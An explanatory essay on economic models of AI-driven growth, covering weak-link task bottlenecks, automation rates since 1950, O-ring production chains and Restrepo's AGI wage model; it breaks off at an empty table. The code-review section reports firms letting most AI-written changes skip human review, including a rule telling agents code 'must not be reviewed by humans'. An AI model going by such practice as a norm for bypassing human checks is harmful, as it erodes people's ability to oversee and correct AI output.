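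How much richer people become depends on σ. Suppose that half of all workers start in each sector. As code becomes free, all of them end up building houses, and the formula with moving workers gives the total gain. People end up twice as well off at a σ of 0 (Coey's simplest case), 2.7 times as well off at 0.3, four times at 0.5, and about a thousand times at 0.9. Coey is right that the final growth rate doesn't measure this gain, since growth falls to zero in every case. But at the σ that Jones and Tonetti use, unlimited code less than triples income, because people still want houses.

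The objection matters less for the 19 percent figure, because that figure is a change in the level of output and, in the model, already includes everything that unlimited cognitive work is worth to people. Coey observes that if statisticians valued all output at fixed old prices, GDP would look very different, because the value of the code could grow without limit. That would mislead in the other direction, by pricing the billionth program as if programs were still scarce.

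He argues that yearly growth rates, added up over the whole transition, track living standards only if people at every income level divide their spending in the same way when they face the same prices. But richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on services. Statisticians also struggle to account for better quality and new goods. If AI research led to a drug for a previously untreatable disease, there would be no earlier price to compare it with, and GDP would include its sales but not what the drug was worth to the patients who survived.

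## How fast growth can rise while some tasks still need people

Estimates of a one-time jump in output assume that a fixed group of tasks becomes free overnight. In practice, firms automate a few tasks at a time, and machines keep improving at the tasks they already do, so the gains arrive over decades. Forecasts of the resulting growth rate in 2040 range from a little over 2 percent a year to more than 30 percent.

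### Steady automation gives steady growth

In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, automation and the falling price of machine-made output have offsetting effects on capital's share of income. Farming and manufacturing shrink as a share of the economy throughout, and capital's share holds steady only because more work keeps being automated.

Suppose that firms automate a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, and that there is no other technical progress. Output per person then grows in the long run at

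x / (1 − σ)

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With x at 1 percent and σ at 0.5, growth is 2 percent a year. Half of that comes from workers crowding into fewer tasks, which gives each of those tasks 1 percent more labour every year. The other half comes from the list of scarce tasks getting shorter, which leaves less to hold output back.

In the formula, growth depends on the share of the remaining tasks that firms automate each year, not on how many tasks remain. An economy that has automated 90 percent of its tasks grows at about the same rate as one that has automated 99 percent if both automate the same share of what's left each year. Growth speeds up only if that share rises, and the dispute over explosive growth is largely about whether it will.

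In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines get better at a task as they accumulate data on it, and firms put extra capital into tasks where data are scarce. Machines on newly automated tasks then improve about as fast as machines on old ones. The effect of automation on capital's share outweighs the effect of falling prices, so the share rises even though tasks are complements. This result depends on firms being able to collect useful data on the hard tasks, which seems easier for driving than for rewiring old buildings.

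### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimated how much past growth depended on handing tasks to machines. They studied total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional workers, schooling and machines do not explain. In their model it has two parts:

productivity growth = growth common to all tasks + capital's share × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

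In American private business, productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share of income averaged 35 percent. By one estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and the productivity growth common to both was about −0.1 percent a year. Nearly all productivity growth therefore came from machines getting better.

Switching from people to machines brings no immediate gain. A farmer who replaces hired threshers with a combine harvester in the year the two cost the same saves no money that year. The gain comes over the following decades, because harvesters keep improving and hired threshers hardly do.

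Jones and Tonetti then imagined that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines went on improving at their actual pace. The machines' output would have become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 would be close to zero, instead of 42 percent. Fast improvement would have applied to an ever smaller part of the economy, so productivity growth would have been about 1 percentage point a year lower, a loss of 87 percent. When they repeated the exercise for single industries, with automation of new tasks stopping in 1987, the loss was 57 percent in car making, 50 percent in retail and software, and 20 percent in computers, where the common part of productivity growth was also very fast.

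The 87 percent figure comes from version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026, and earlier estimates differed. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti estimated the loss at essentially all productivity growth. According to a summary of their February talk in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), automation accounted for around half of past growth.

Government statistics supply almost everything in the calculation except the automation rate x. To estimate x, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, they asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could do in principle and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then asked it to estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. For private business, the average rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which makes x about 1.7 percent a year.

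ChatGPT's estimates are an odd foundation for a historical finding, and in their January draft Jones and Tonetti called them "the key 'weak link' in our results so far". In their printed instructions for the car industry, they ask ChatGPT to consider the fraction of farms that have automated each task, evidently a leftover from the version for agriculture. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

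They also checked what happens if some of their assumptions are wrong:

| Assumption | Machines' lead over people (at least) | Productivity growth lost by stopping in 1950 (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3, ChatGPT's automation rate | 3.6 points a year | 87% |
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, half of ChatGPT's rate | 0.1 points | not given |

A loss of 134 percent means productivity would have fallen. The last row is worrying because, if the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' lead could be as small as 0.1 points. Stopping automation in 1950 might then have reduced growth by at most about 0.04 points a year, out of 1.2. These are minimum estimates, so the true loss could still be large, but the method would no longer show it.

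An error of that size is easy to imagine. If a third of tasks had been automated by 1950, half the automation rate would have brought the share to about 64 percent by 2023 instead of 81 percent. It would be hard to tell those two figures apart confidently, because the measured share depends on how finely one divides work into tasks and on what counts as automating them.

### Three futures

In Jones and Tonetti's model of future growth, automation and invention reinforce each other. Firms spend a fixed share of output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines a great deal and people slightly, by 0.5 percent a year. As machines improve, firms give them more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Research in the model uses the same mix of tasks as all other work, so automating the economy also automates invention.

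Past data can't show whether machines will ever be able to do the hardest tasks, so Jones and Tonetti simulated three possibilities. The table gives the results when machines keep improving at the historical pace of private business.

| What happens to human tasks | Capital's share of income | Growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them by some date | rises to 100% | explodes |
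| 3% of tasks stay with people for good | falls to zero | rises at first, then falls to about 0.5% a year |
| They shrink toward zero but never run out | stays at about 36% | keeps rising, toward 19% a year |

Income follows indistinguishable paths in all three cases for the next 75 years, even though the cases are very different. In 2060, income per person is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Growth speeds up slowly because people still do some tasks in every case, and productivity in those tasks rises slowly.

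Workers end up with all of the income only in the future where 3 percent of tasks always need people. That future also has the slowest growth in the end. But with people concentrated on 3 percent of tasks instead of today's 19 percent, and a σ of 0.3, the model's output formula gives an income per person about 18 times today's, before counting any improvement in people themselves. Baumol's slowdown would come only after most of the gains.

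Jones and Tonetti also simulated a much faster case, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Machines then improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes a real economy, since it includes machines, workers and ideas but no land, energy or raw materials. The starting growth rate is also about twice the long-run American rate, so the simulated economy already differs from the real one at the start.

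Those numbers are also from the March draft. On 1 May 2026, Jones showed a newer run of the model in which growth in the fast case starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 7.3 percent by 2030 and 13 percent by 2040. By 2050, income per person is 23.5 times the old trend, compared with 7.4 times in the March draft. In July, Bayesian Investor quoted the 13 percent figure along with a σ of 0.2 instead of 0.3. The results for the historical pace barely changed between March and May, but the fast case is far more sensitive because small differences in the growth rate compound quickly once faster growth leads to still faster growth.

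### When growth feeds on itself

Whether growth explodes when human tasks shrink toward zero depends on how strongly growth feeds back into more growth, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number they call Φ (phi). If total output rises by 1 percent, firms spend 1 percent more on research, and the resulting ideas and automation eventually raise income per person by Φ percent. That increase pays for more research, and so on. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, because each round is larger than the last, but settles down if Φ is below 1, because each round is smaller.

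Φ is 0.95 at the historical pace and 2.06 at the pace of the computer industry. A simpler expression, which is close to the full one, shows where these values come from:

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + x / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

The term x / (1 − σ) is the growth rate from steady automation. Historically, people have improved by 0.5 percent a year, x has been 1.7 percent and output has grown by 3 percent. With σ at 0.3, these rates give a Φ of about 1. If x is instead about 4 percent, as in the computer industry, Φ is about 2. A lower σ reduces Φ, so stronger complementarity between tasks makes an explosion less likely.

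When Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent and Φ at 0.95, that is 19 percent a year. If the population stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero, because nothing would start off each new round. The result also swings wildly with small changes in Φ. At 0.90 growth would be 9 percent a year, and at 0.98 it would be 49 percent. If firms automated tasks at half the rate that ChatGPT estimated, and nothing else in the expression changed, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth about 1.3 percent.

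The January draft had Φ above 1, so within about ten weeks the forecast for the same economy at the historical pace changed from an eventual explosion to none. The forecast for the next few decades changed much less, with the extra income in 2060 falling from 19 percent in January to 13 percent in March. The model's forecast of slow acceleration at the historical pace is therefore fairly consistent, provided that the automation rate is right, but its forecast for the distant future is close to guesswork.

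### Will the last tasks go faster?

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the arguments for and against explosive growth. They agree that tasks are complements but think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth if full automation is possible, because most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks.

Suppose that firms automate 1 percent of all tasks every year, instead of a fixed fraction of the tasks that remain. When people still do half of the tasks, this is 2 percent of what remains. When they do only 5 percent, it is a fifth. The formula for steady automation, with σ at 0.3, then gives these growth rates:

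| Tasks that people still do | Fraction of them that firms automate that year | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 3% |
| 20% | 5% | 7% |
| 5% | 20% | 29% |
| 2% | 50% | 71% |

The high growth figures would arrive later than the formula implies, because it assumes that firms can build machines as fast as they need them. The pattern still matters, though. If firms automate a constant share of all tasks each year, growth explodes when few tasks are left, but if they automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth stays steady.

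ChatGPT's estimates suggest that firms have automated a roughly constant fraction of the remaining tasks since 1950, between 1.6 and 1.9 percent a year. As a share of all tasks, the rate fell from about 0.9 percent a year between 1950 and 1975 to 0.7 percent between 1975 and 2000, and 0.4 percent since. The last tasks seem to be the hard ones, as one would expect if firms automate the easier work first.

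Bayesian Investor argues that general-purpose AI has broken this pattern. The post predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case. It claims that Jones's model would give the same answer if it included the post's prediction that robots will match people by about 2030. This is roughly true. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30 percent requires firms to automate about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year. That is about twelve times the historical rate and five times the rate in the computer industry, but a robot that could learn any job would let firms automate many tasks at once.

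The disagreement is therefore about robots and has little to do with economics. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes once machines can do everything. Bayesian Investor is right that their data are old, since the industry series end between 2017 and 2021 and the one for private business ends in 2023. But physical machines can be slow to arrive. Jones's example is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Even if a capable robot existed, someone would still have to build factories and produce enough robots to replace a workforce.

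Workers also have to move to the tasks that still need people. *GATE* (2025) describes a model of AI and growth from Epoch AI, the research group that published Barnett's estimate. The model also treats tasks as complements, and it assumes that workers who lose their tasks can easily switch to the remaining ones. *GATE* acknowledges that this assumption makes bottlenecks relatively weak and the forecast relatively aggressive. Jones and Tonetti make the same assumption, so difficulty switching tasks does not explain the slow growth in their model.

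If workers could not switch tasks at all, the part of growth that comes from people crowding into fewer tasks would disappear. At a σ of 0.3, steady automation at the historical pace would then produce growth of about 0.7 percent a year instead of 2.4. Retraining takes time, so even the slow forecast could overstate growth in the first decades. Faster automation would make the problem worse, because more people would have to change jobs each year.

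### Research has bottlenecks too

AI could also speed up growth by improving research itself. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the number of new ideas each year is proportional to

R^λ × Q^ϕ

where R is research spending and Q is the stock of existing ideas. They set λ (lambda) at 1 and ϕ (a small phi, different from Φ) at −2, following earlier research. So when the stock of ideas doubles, a dollar of research produces only a quarter as many new ones. This captures the common finding that ideas get harder to find.

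Coey doubts that these two numbers will stay the same. AI can help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise ϕ, and choose better experiments, which would raise λ. A small change would alter the forecast. Φ is proportional to λ / (1 − ϕ), so raising ϕ from −2 to −1.85 takes Φ from 0.95 to 1, the threshold for an explosion. Raising it to −1 takes Φ to about 1.4. Coey has only anecdotes to support a higher ϕ, but Jones and Tonetti's data come mostly from before AI could have had this effect, so they don't rule it out.

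In the single stock of ideas he criticises, an advance in AI software that makes the next advance easier counts the same as an advance in plumbing, so the model can't represent AI that improves itself. He suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that firms could build up through investment. This may change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they are good enough to do. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they multiplied faster than ordinary machines or could do tasks that other machines could not.

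*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes a recent model by other economists that includes more than one kind of idea, in a network of innovations. In that model, growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model has a similar condition, since growth explodes at the computer industry's rate of automation but not at the historical rate. Even with more than one kind of idea, predicting whether growth will explode requires an estimate of how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks.

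The counterargument is that research itself consists of complementary tasks. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University and one of Aghion's co-authors, made this argument in a 2025 paper. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, research steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit how much AI can help produce ideas. In the abstract of his 2026 paper, Charles Jones gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

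Benjamin Jones, like Jones and Tonetti, measures tasks by their share of spending, so the formula for free tasks gives a rough estimate of how much AI could raise research output. If AI does unlimited amounts of the work that takes up half of research spending, and σ is 0.3, research output rises by about 35 percent. If that work takes up 90 percent of spending, output rises about 2.7-fold. Those figures assume that the scientists whose work AI takes over stop doing research. If all research spending went on people and they all moved to the remaining tasks, the increases would be about 2.7-fold and 27-fold. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether scientists can switch tasks, such as whether a data analyst can become an experimenter.

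Aghion and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI slows research or even stops it. Inventors profit partly by taking customers from earlier inventors. If AI makes it easier to copy or overtake a new product, and some steps of research still need people, the expected profit may no longer cover those people's wages. This depends on how well patents and secrecy protect inventors, and it would matter less for government-funded research.

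Past growth supports the cautious view. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's work by the managing editor of the journal that published it, notes that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Electric power, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived in that time, and many of these inventions automated parts of research, but none changed the long-run growth rate. Jones thinks they may only have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may do the same.

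The record of earlier research tools is good evidence that automating some steps in research doesn't make growth explode. It is much weaker evidence about automating all of them, because with every one of those tools, scientists still chose the question, designed the experiment and judged the result.

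## When AI speeds up one step of a job and people do the next

The scientists who used those tools still did every step of their work except the one the tools sped up. Many people who use AI are now in the same position. AI drafts a contract or a program in minutes, but a person has to check the draft before anyone relies on it. If checking takes as long as before, drafts pile up and the firm can work only as fast as its checkers. Economists had a theory of work done in successive steps long before AI could draft anything, and software companies now keep records detailed enough to test it.

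### Steps whose quality multiplies

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took his title from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the temperature at launch made its O-rings, a kind of rubber seal, malfunction. In his model a product takes n tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives her work on average. A q of 0.95 can mean that she ruins one product in twenty, or that she always takes 5 percent off the value. Leaving machines aside, expected output is

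Y = n · B · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

where B is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. If ten workers each have a q of 0.95, the product keeps 60 percent of its full value. At 0.99 it keeps 90 percent, so workers who are about 4 percent better at each task turn out products worth half as much again. Extra hands don't help, because two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. This is stricter than the models built on σ, the elasticity of substitution, in which extra hours on a scarce task always add something.

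Because the q's multiply, a careful worker is worth more among careful colleagues. If nine colleagues have a q of 0.95, a one-point improvement by the tenth worker adds 0.63 points to the value of the product. If the other nine, whether people or machines, never make mistakes, it adds a full point. Kremer concluded that the firms with the best staff bid the most for the next good worker, which would explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks.

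When tasks follow one another, their order matters too. One of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if he found the work acceptable. In this version of the model, competition assigns the most reliable people to the last steps, because a mistake there ruins a more valuable object. Someone who checks AI's work before it reaches a customer is doing one of those last steps.

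*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) added automation to this kind of model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over some of them at a given quality, the worker spends the freed hours on the rest and does them better. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can take more care over strategy.

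### A ten-hour job that shrinks to two

Suppose that a surveyor needs ten hours to report on a house, two for inspecting it and eight for work at her desk, and that she charges $1,000. AI then takes over the desk work. She could use the freed time to survey more houses, and how many depends on what the AI's work still demands of her:

| What AI does | Her time per house | Houses in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
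| Nothing | 10 hours | 1 |
| Makes desk work ten times faster | 2.8 hours | 3.6 |
| Does all the desk work | 2 hours | 5 |
| Does all of it, but she checks for an hour | 3 hours | 3.3 |
| Does all of it, but she checks for five hours | 7 hours | 1.4 |

She can survey at most five houses in the ten hours, however good the AI gets at desk work. If the fee stays the same, she could earn up to $5,000. If rival surveyors use the same AI and compete the fee down to $200, she is back to $1,000. Surveyors then all stay fully employed only if people order five times as many surveys. If people order twice as many, three surveyors in five have no work.

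The surveyor could instead spend the time she saves on inspecting one house better, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model. Suppose the job has ten one-hour steps, two of them inspections, and the quality of the report is the product of the quality of each step. If AI does the other eight steps, she has five hours for each inspection. She finds more faults and makes each inspection 1.5 times as good, so the two together are 2.25 times as good as before. Whether the report improves depends on how well AI does the other eight steps.

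| Quality of each AI step, against hers | The eight AI steps together | Value of the report, against the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 95% | 0.66 | 1.49 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.38 |

If AI does each step 90 percent as well as the worker did, the report comes out slightly worse, even with all her extra attention. In a job like this one, small differences in AI quality matter a great deal.

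Suppose AI does the desk work as well as she does. The report is then worth $2,250 and nobody can produce it without her, so her pay could more than double. Then AI learns to inspect houses as well as she used to in an hour. Customers can now get a report worth $1,000 for free, so they will pay her at most $1,250 for the better one. If she can earn $1,000 a day elsewhere, she leaves once AI's inspections are about 12 percent better than her old ones. AI takes over both inspections on the same day, because if it took over only one, her contribution would be worth less than she could earn elsewhere. Gans and Goldfarb find more generally that firms may have to automate several tasks at once, even when machine quality improves smoothly.

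They also conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that the usual exposure indices, which count how many of a job's tasks AI could do, overstate job losses when tasks are complements. The surveyor would score 80 percent on such an index just as her pay was doubling. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a blog post about the paper, cites it as a further reason to think that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. That argument holds only while automation stays partial. In the example, the surveyor's pay starts to fall as soon as AI can do the last steps passably.

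The number and order of the steps also affect the outcome. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that bringing AI into an organisation is expensive, so a firm is more likely to pay for it if AI can automate a whole job. A job with two tasks is therefore at greater risk than a job with ten. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps and find that gains depend on whether the steps AI can do are next to each other. If the surveyor's eight desk steps come in a row, she might check the result once, for 15 minutes, and manage 4.4 houses in ten hours. If she has to check after each step, she manages 2.5. They also find in the data that AI is more likely to do a step when it does the neighbouring ones.

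### One company that doubled its code

Programmers submit changes to a company's software as pull requests, which colleagues review before someone merges them into the shared code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked for merged pull requests per engineer to double within a year, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after taking up AI tools with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

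Pull requests per active developer at one company rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed there. The main estimate of AI's own effect is a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods give a smaller jump at adoption, and one of those jumps could not be distinguished from zero. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. The main tool's cost rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and its cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

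The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold while the total number of pull requests tripled, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. Review changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra ones by approving twice as many as before without comment.

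Human review slowed work down. AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. Among merged pull requests that got a written human review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and still about 73 hours in 2026. Yet output doubled because the company let most changes bypass human review, so review limited output only while the company required it.

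It is much harder to tell whether this lowered the quality of the company's code. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so these authors seem to have been generally busier. He and colleagues acknowledge that such measures miss outages and code that later proves hard to maintain. The steady merge rate is weak evidence too, because more lenient review lets through more bad changes. Much of the old human review may have added little, or the problems from skipping it may not have appeared yet, and ten months of data from one company can't settle which.

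The step people do after AI isn't always review. He et al. found that adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the gain was only about 12 percent and not statistically significant. The researchers can't separate the effect of the code's age from the effect of the older technology it uses.

### From code to software that people use

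A broader study follows software further along the chain. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined Microsoft's records of AI use with the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. With all three in use, developers' output had risen by these multiples:

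| Stage | Output after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, is up 180 percent, but releases are up only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues estimate that this pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. Their estimate is based on AI use, and it is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti borrowed from research on factories and other industries. At 0.25, the formula for free tasks gives a gain of 26 percent if AI makes free the tasks that account for half of all software spending. A 30 percent rise in releases is therefore roughly what a strong bottleneck would produce.

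But the study infers the bottleneck from the shrinking gains, without observing reviewers directly. The gains would also shrink if AI wrote long-winded code, or if developers put more features into each release. Placebo tests on non-AI coding tools support the study's careful matching, but developers still chose when to adopt AI. GitHub also has little public data on the software that companies write for their own use, where review may be stricter.

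After release, software still has to find users. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of the stores from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any store, and a larger share of new apps found hardly any users. Either the extra apps are poor or people need time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

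### Books, motors and telephones

The same thing seems to have happened to books. Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that AI tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. Faster writing doesn't give readers more hours to read, so the scarce human step here is the customer's reading, which publishers can't automate.

The limit is easier to see in a factory, because every motor has to pass through every station. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes robots that insert and solder cables on a working production line for electric motors in Pohang, South Korea. The robots learned each task from less than 20 minutes of real-world data. If a stage like this took a tenth of the total working time on each motor, doubling its speed would raise the factory's output by about 5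 percent, and even making it instantaneous would raise output by only about 11 percent.

A human step can also delay the adoption of machines. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied how AT&T, the American telephone company, replaced the operators who connected calls. Operators' work was tied to so many other parts of the business that it was hard to automate on its own. Automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as the equipment improved and service areas grew. Software firms that want to automate review have far less equipment to replace.

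### How quickly the limit moves

At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed more pull requests than people did within months of the new target. StrongDM, a software company, has gone further and tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans," according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). In that paper's survey, developers who used AI reviewers did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code. AI review may still help, since the developers with the longest queues may be the ones who use it.

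The change has been slower in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period studied, 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without such traces, the same share as in early 2024, but the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among the heaviest automators, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30 percent, though it was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents arrived.

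The bottleneck also moves within AI research. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been below that of people. Help with research infrastructure used to be a bottleneck, but agents now do so much of this troubleshooting that several teams reported falling attendance at their help sessions, and one team stopped holding them. Planning still accounts for a minimal fraction of what the agents write, and people decide which results to pursue. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, as the weak-links models predict, and expects computing capacity to matter more as other limits ease.

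The most direct measure of the work still left to people covers tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks this long that agents completed successfully. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases the classifier could not decide. The figure doesn't reflect the time people spent on tasks that failed. Above all, OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions lasted. If each task needs one ten-minute intervention, a researcher could steer 48 tasks in an eight-hour day, but if the intervention takes two hours, she could steer only four.

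## Pay and the labour share once every essential task can be automated

In the weak-links models, people keep a large share of income because they do something that machines cannot. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what would happen to pay if machines could do all of that work too, including the interventions that OpenAI's researchers still make, given enough compute (the computing capacity available to run AI systems). In the model, workers as a group earn more than they did before AI, but their share of national income falls to zero. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

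### Two premises and two kinds of work

Restrepo first assumes that computers can do every kind of economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute. He calls the technology for this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. For each kind of work, α is the number of units of compute that replace one unit of human work. If α is large, automation is possible but takes a lot of compute, so firms may well leave the work to people. He also assumes that total compute is limited at any given date but grows without end.

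The first premise covers physical jobs as well as office work. In physical jobs, computers would control machines, and "compute" then stands for a bundle of computing and energy. Restrepo also includes work that seems to need a human touch. He imagines a system that matches the best therapists, has perfect information about its patient and is available at any hour, and he doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist instead. If patients do miss something, he assumes that enough extra compute would make up for it. The premise therefore rules out Jones and Tonetti's future in which people permanently keep 3 percent of tasks.

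He then sorts work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either the amount of that work or its price to grow without limit too. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount and the price of that work stay bounded. His examples of likely bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding and housing people, advancing science and national security. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, judging court cases and academic economics.

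This definition of a bottleneck is wider than Jones and Tonetti's idea of a weak link. Suppose the elasticity of substitution (σ) between concerts and other goods is 2, so people readily switch between them. If the number of concerts stays the same while everything else grows a hundredfold, the relative price of a concert still rises tenfold, and it keeps rising as the economy grows. Concerts therefore count as bottleneck work, even though the economy could grow without them. Work is supplementary only if its price eventually levels off.

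### Why machines end up doing all the bottleneck work

Proposition 1 states that machines eventually do all bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may stay human. Output must grow without limit as compute grows, because society could always spread its compute evenly over every kind of work and produce more of everything. If only people did some bottleneck task, the limited number of people would limit how much of it could be done, and by the definition of a bottleneck its price would rise without limit. The value of a unit of compute eventually stops rising, so the task's price would at some point exceed the cost of the compute needed to replace a person, and firms would switch to machines.

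Baumol's cost disease makes stagnant work relatively more expensive, which creates an incentive to automate it. In Baumol's 1967 model the relative cost of this work rises forever because nobody can replace the teacher or the cellist, whereas in Restrepo's model it rises only until replacing them is cheaper than employing them.

Economists' standard objection to this kind of argument is comparative advantage. David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that two countries gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it gives up least to produce. If AI is like a country full of geniuses, it should likewise concentrate on some work and leave the rest to people. In slides for the same paper, Restrepo illustrates the objection with AI baking bread and people making wine.

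If AI made only bread and people made only wine, the output of bread would keep growing with compute while the output of wine stayed fixed with the number of people. The economy would gain a great deal by moving some compute into wine. Ricardo's example allows for this, since only one of the two countries has to specialise. When one country is far larger, it produces both goods and sets their relative price, while the small country specialises in one.

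Comparative advantage still determines what work people do. They move to whichever work saves the most compute, so they have something useful to do however good AI becomes. But this only guarantees that their work is worth something, and how much it is worth doesn't depend on the size of the AI economy.

### A wage measured in compute

The amount of any kind of work that gets done is what people do plus what computers do:

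Xᵢ = Lᵢ + Qᵢ / αᵢ

where Lᵢ is the human labour on task i and Qᵢ the compute on it. One person doing the task therefore frees αᵢ units of compute for other uses. Once computers do some of every task, the economy behaves as if it had a single pool of resources, made up of its compute plus the compute that its workers save. Doubling the pool doubles output, so output is proportional to it:

Y = A · (Q + c₁H₁ + c₂H₂ + …)

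Here Q is total compute, A is the output from one more unit of compute, H₁ is the number of people with the first kind of skill, and c₁ is the largest α among the tasks they can do. This formula is Proposition 2 for the case where all work is a bottleneck. Before AGI, people and machines multiplied each other's output, but afterwards their contributions add up. Output therefore eventually grows as fast as compute (Proposition 3), and a worker's wage is A · c, the value of the compute needed to replace her (Proposition 4).

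People who do supplementary work that no machine does earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost. If they earned more, firms would replace them, so any security these jobs offer depends on low pay. According to Restrepo, so many people are already available for this work that it isn't worth spending compute on.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and two tasks, cooking and nursing, which are complements with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. Before AI, half the workers cook and half nurse, and everyone earns $22,500 a year. It takes one unit of compute to replace a cook and four to replace a nurse.

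| Units of compute | Total output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
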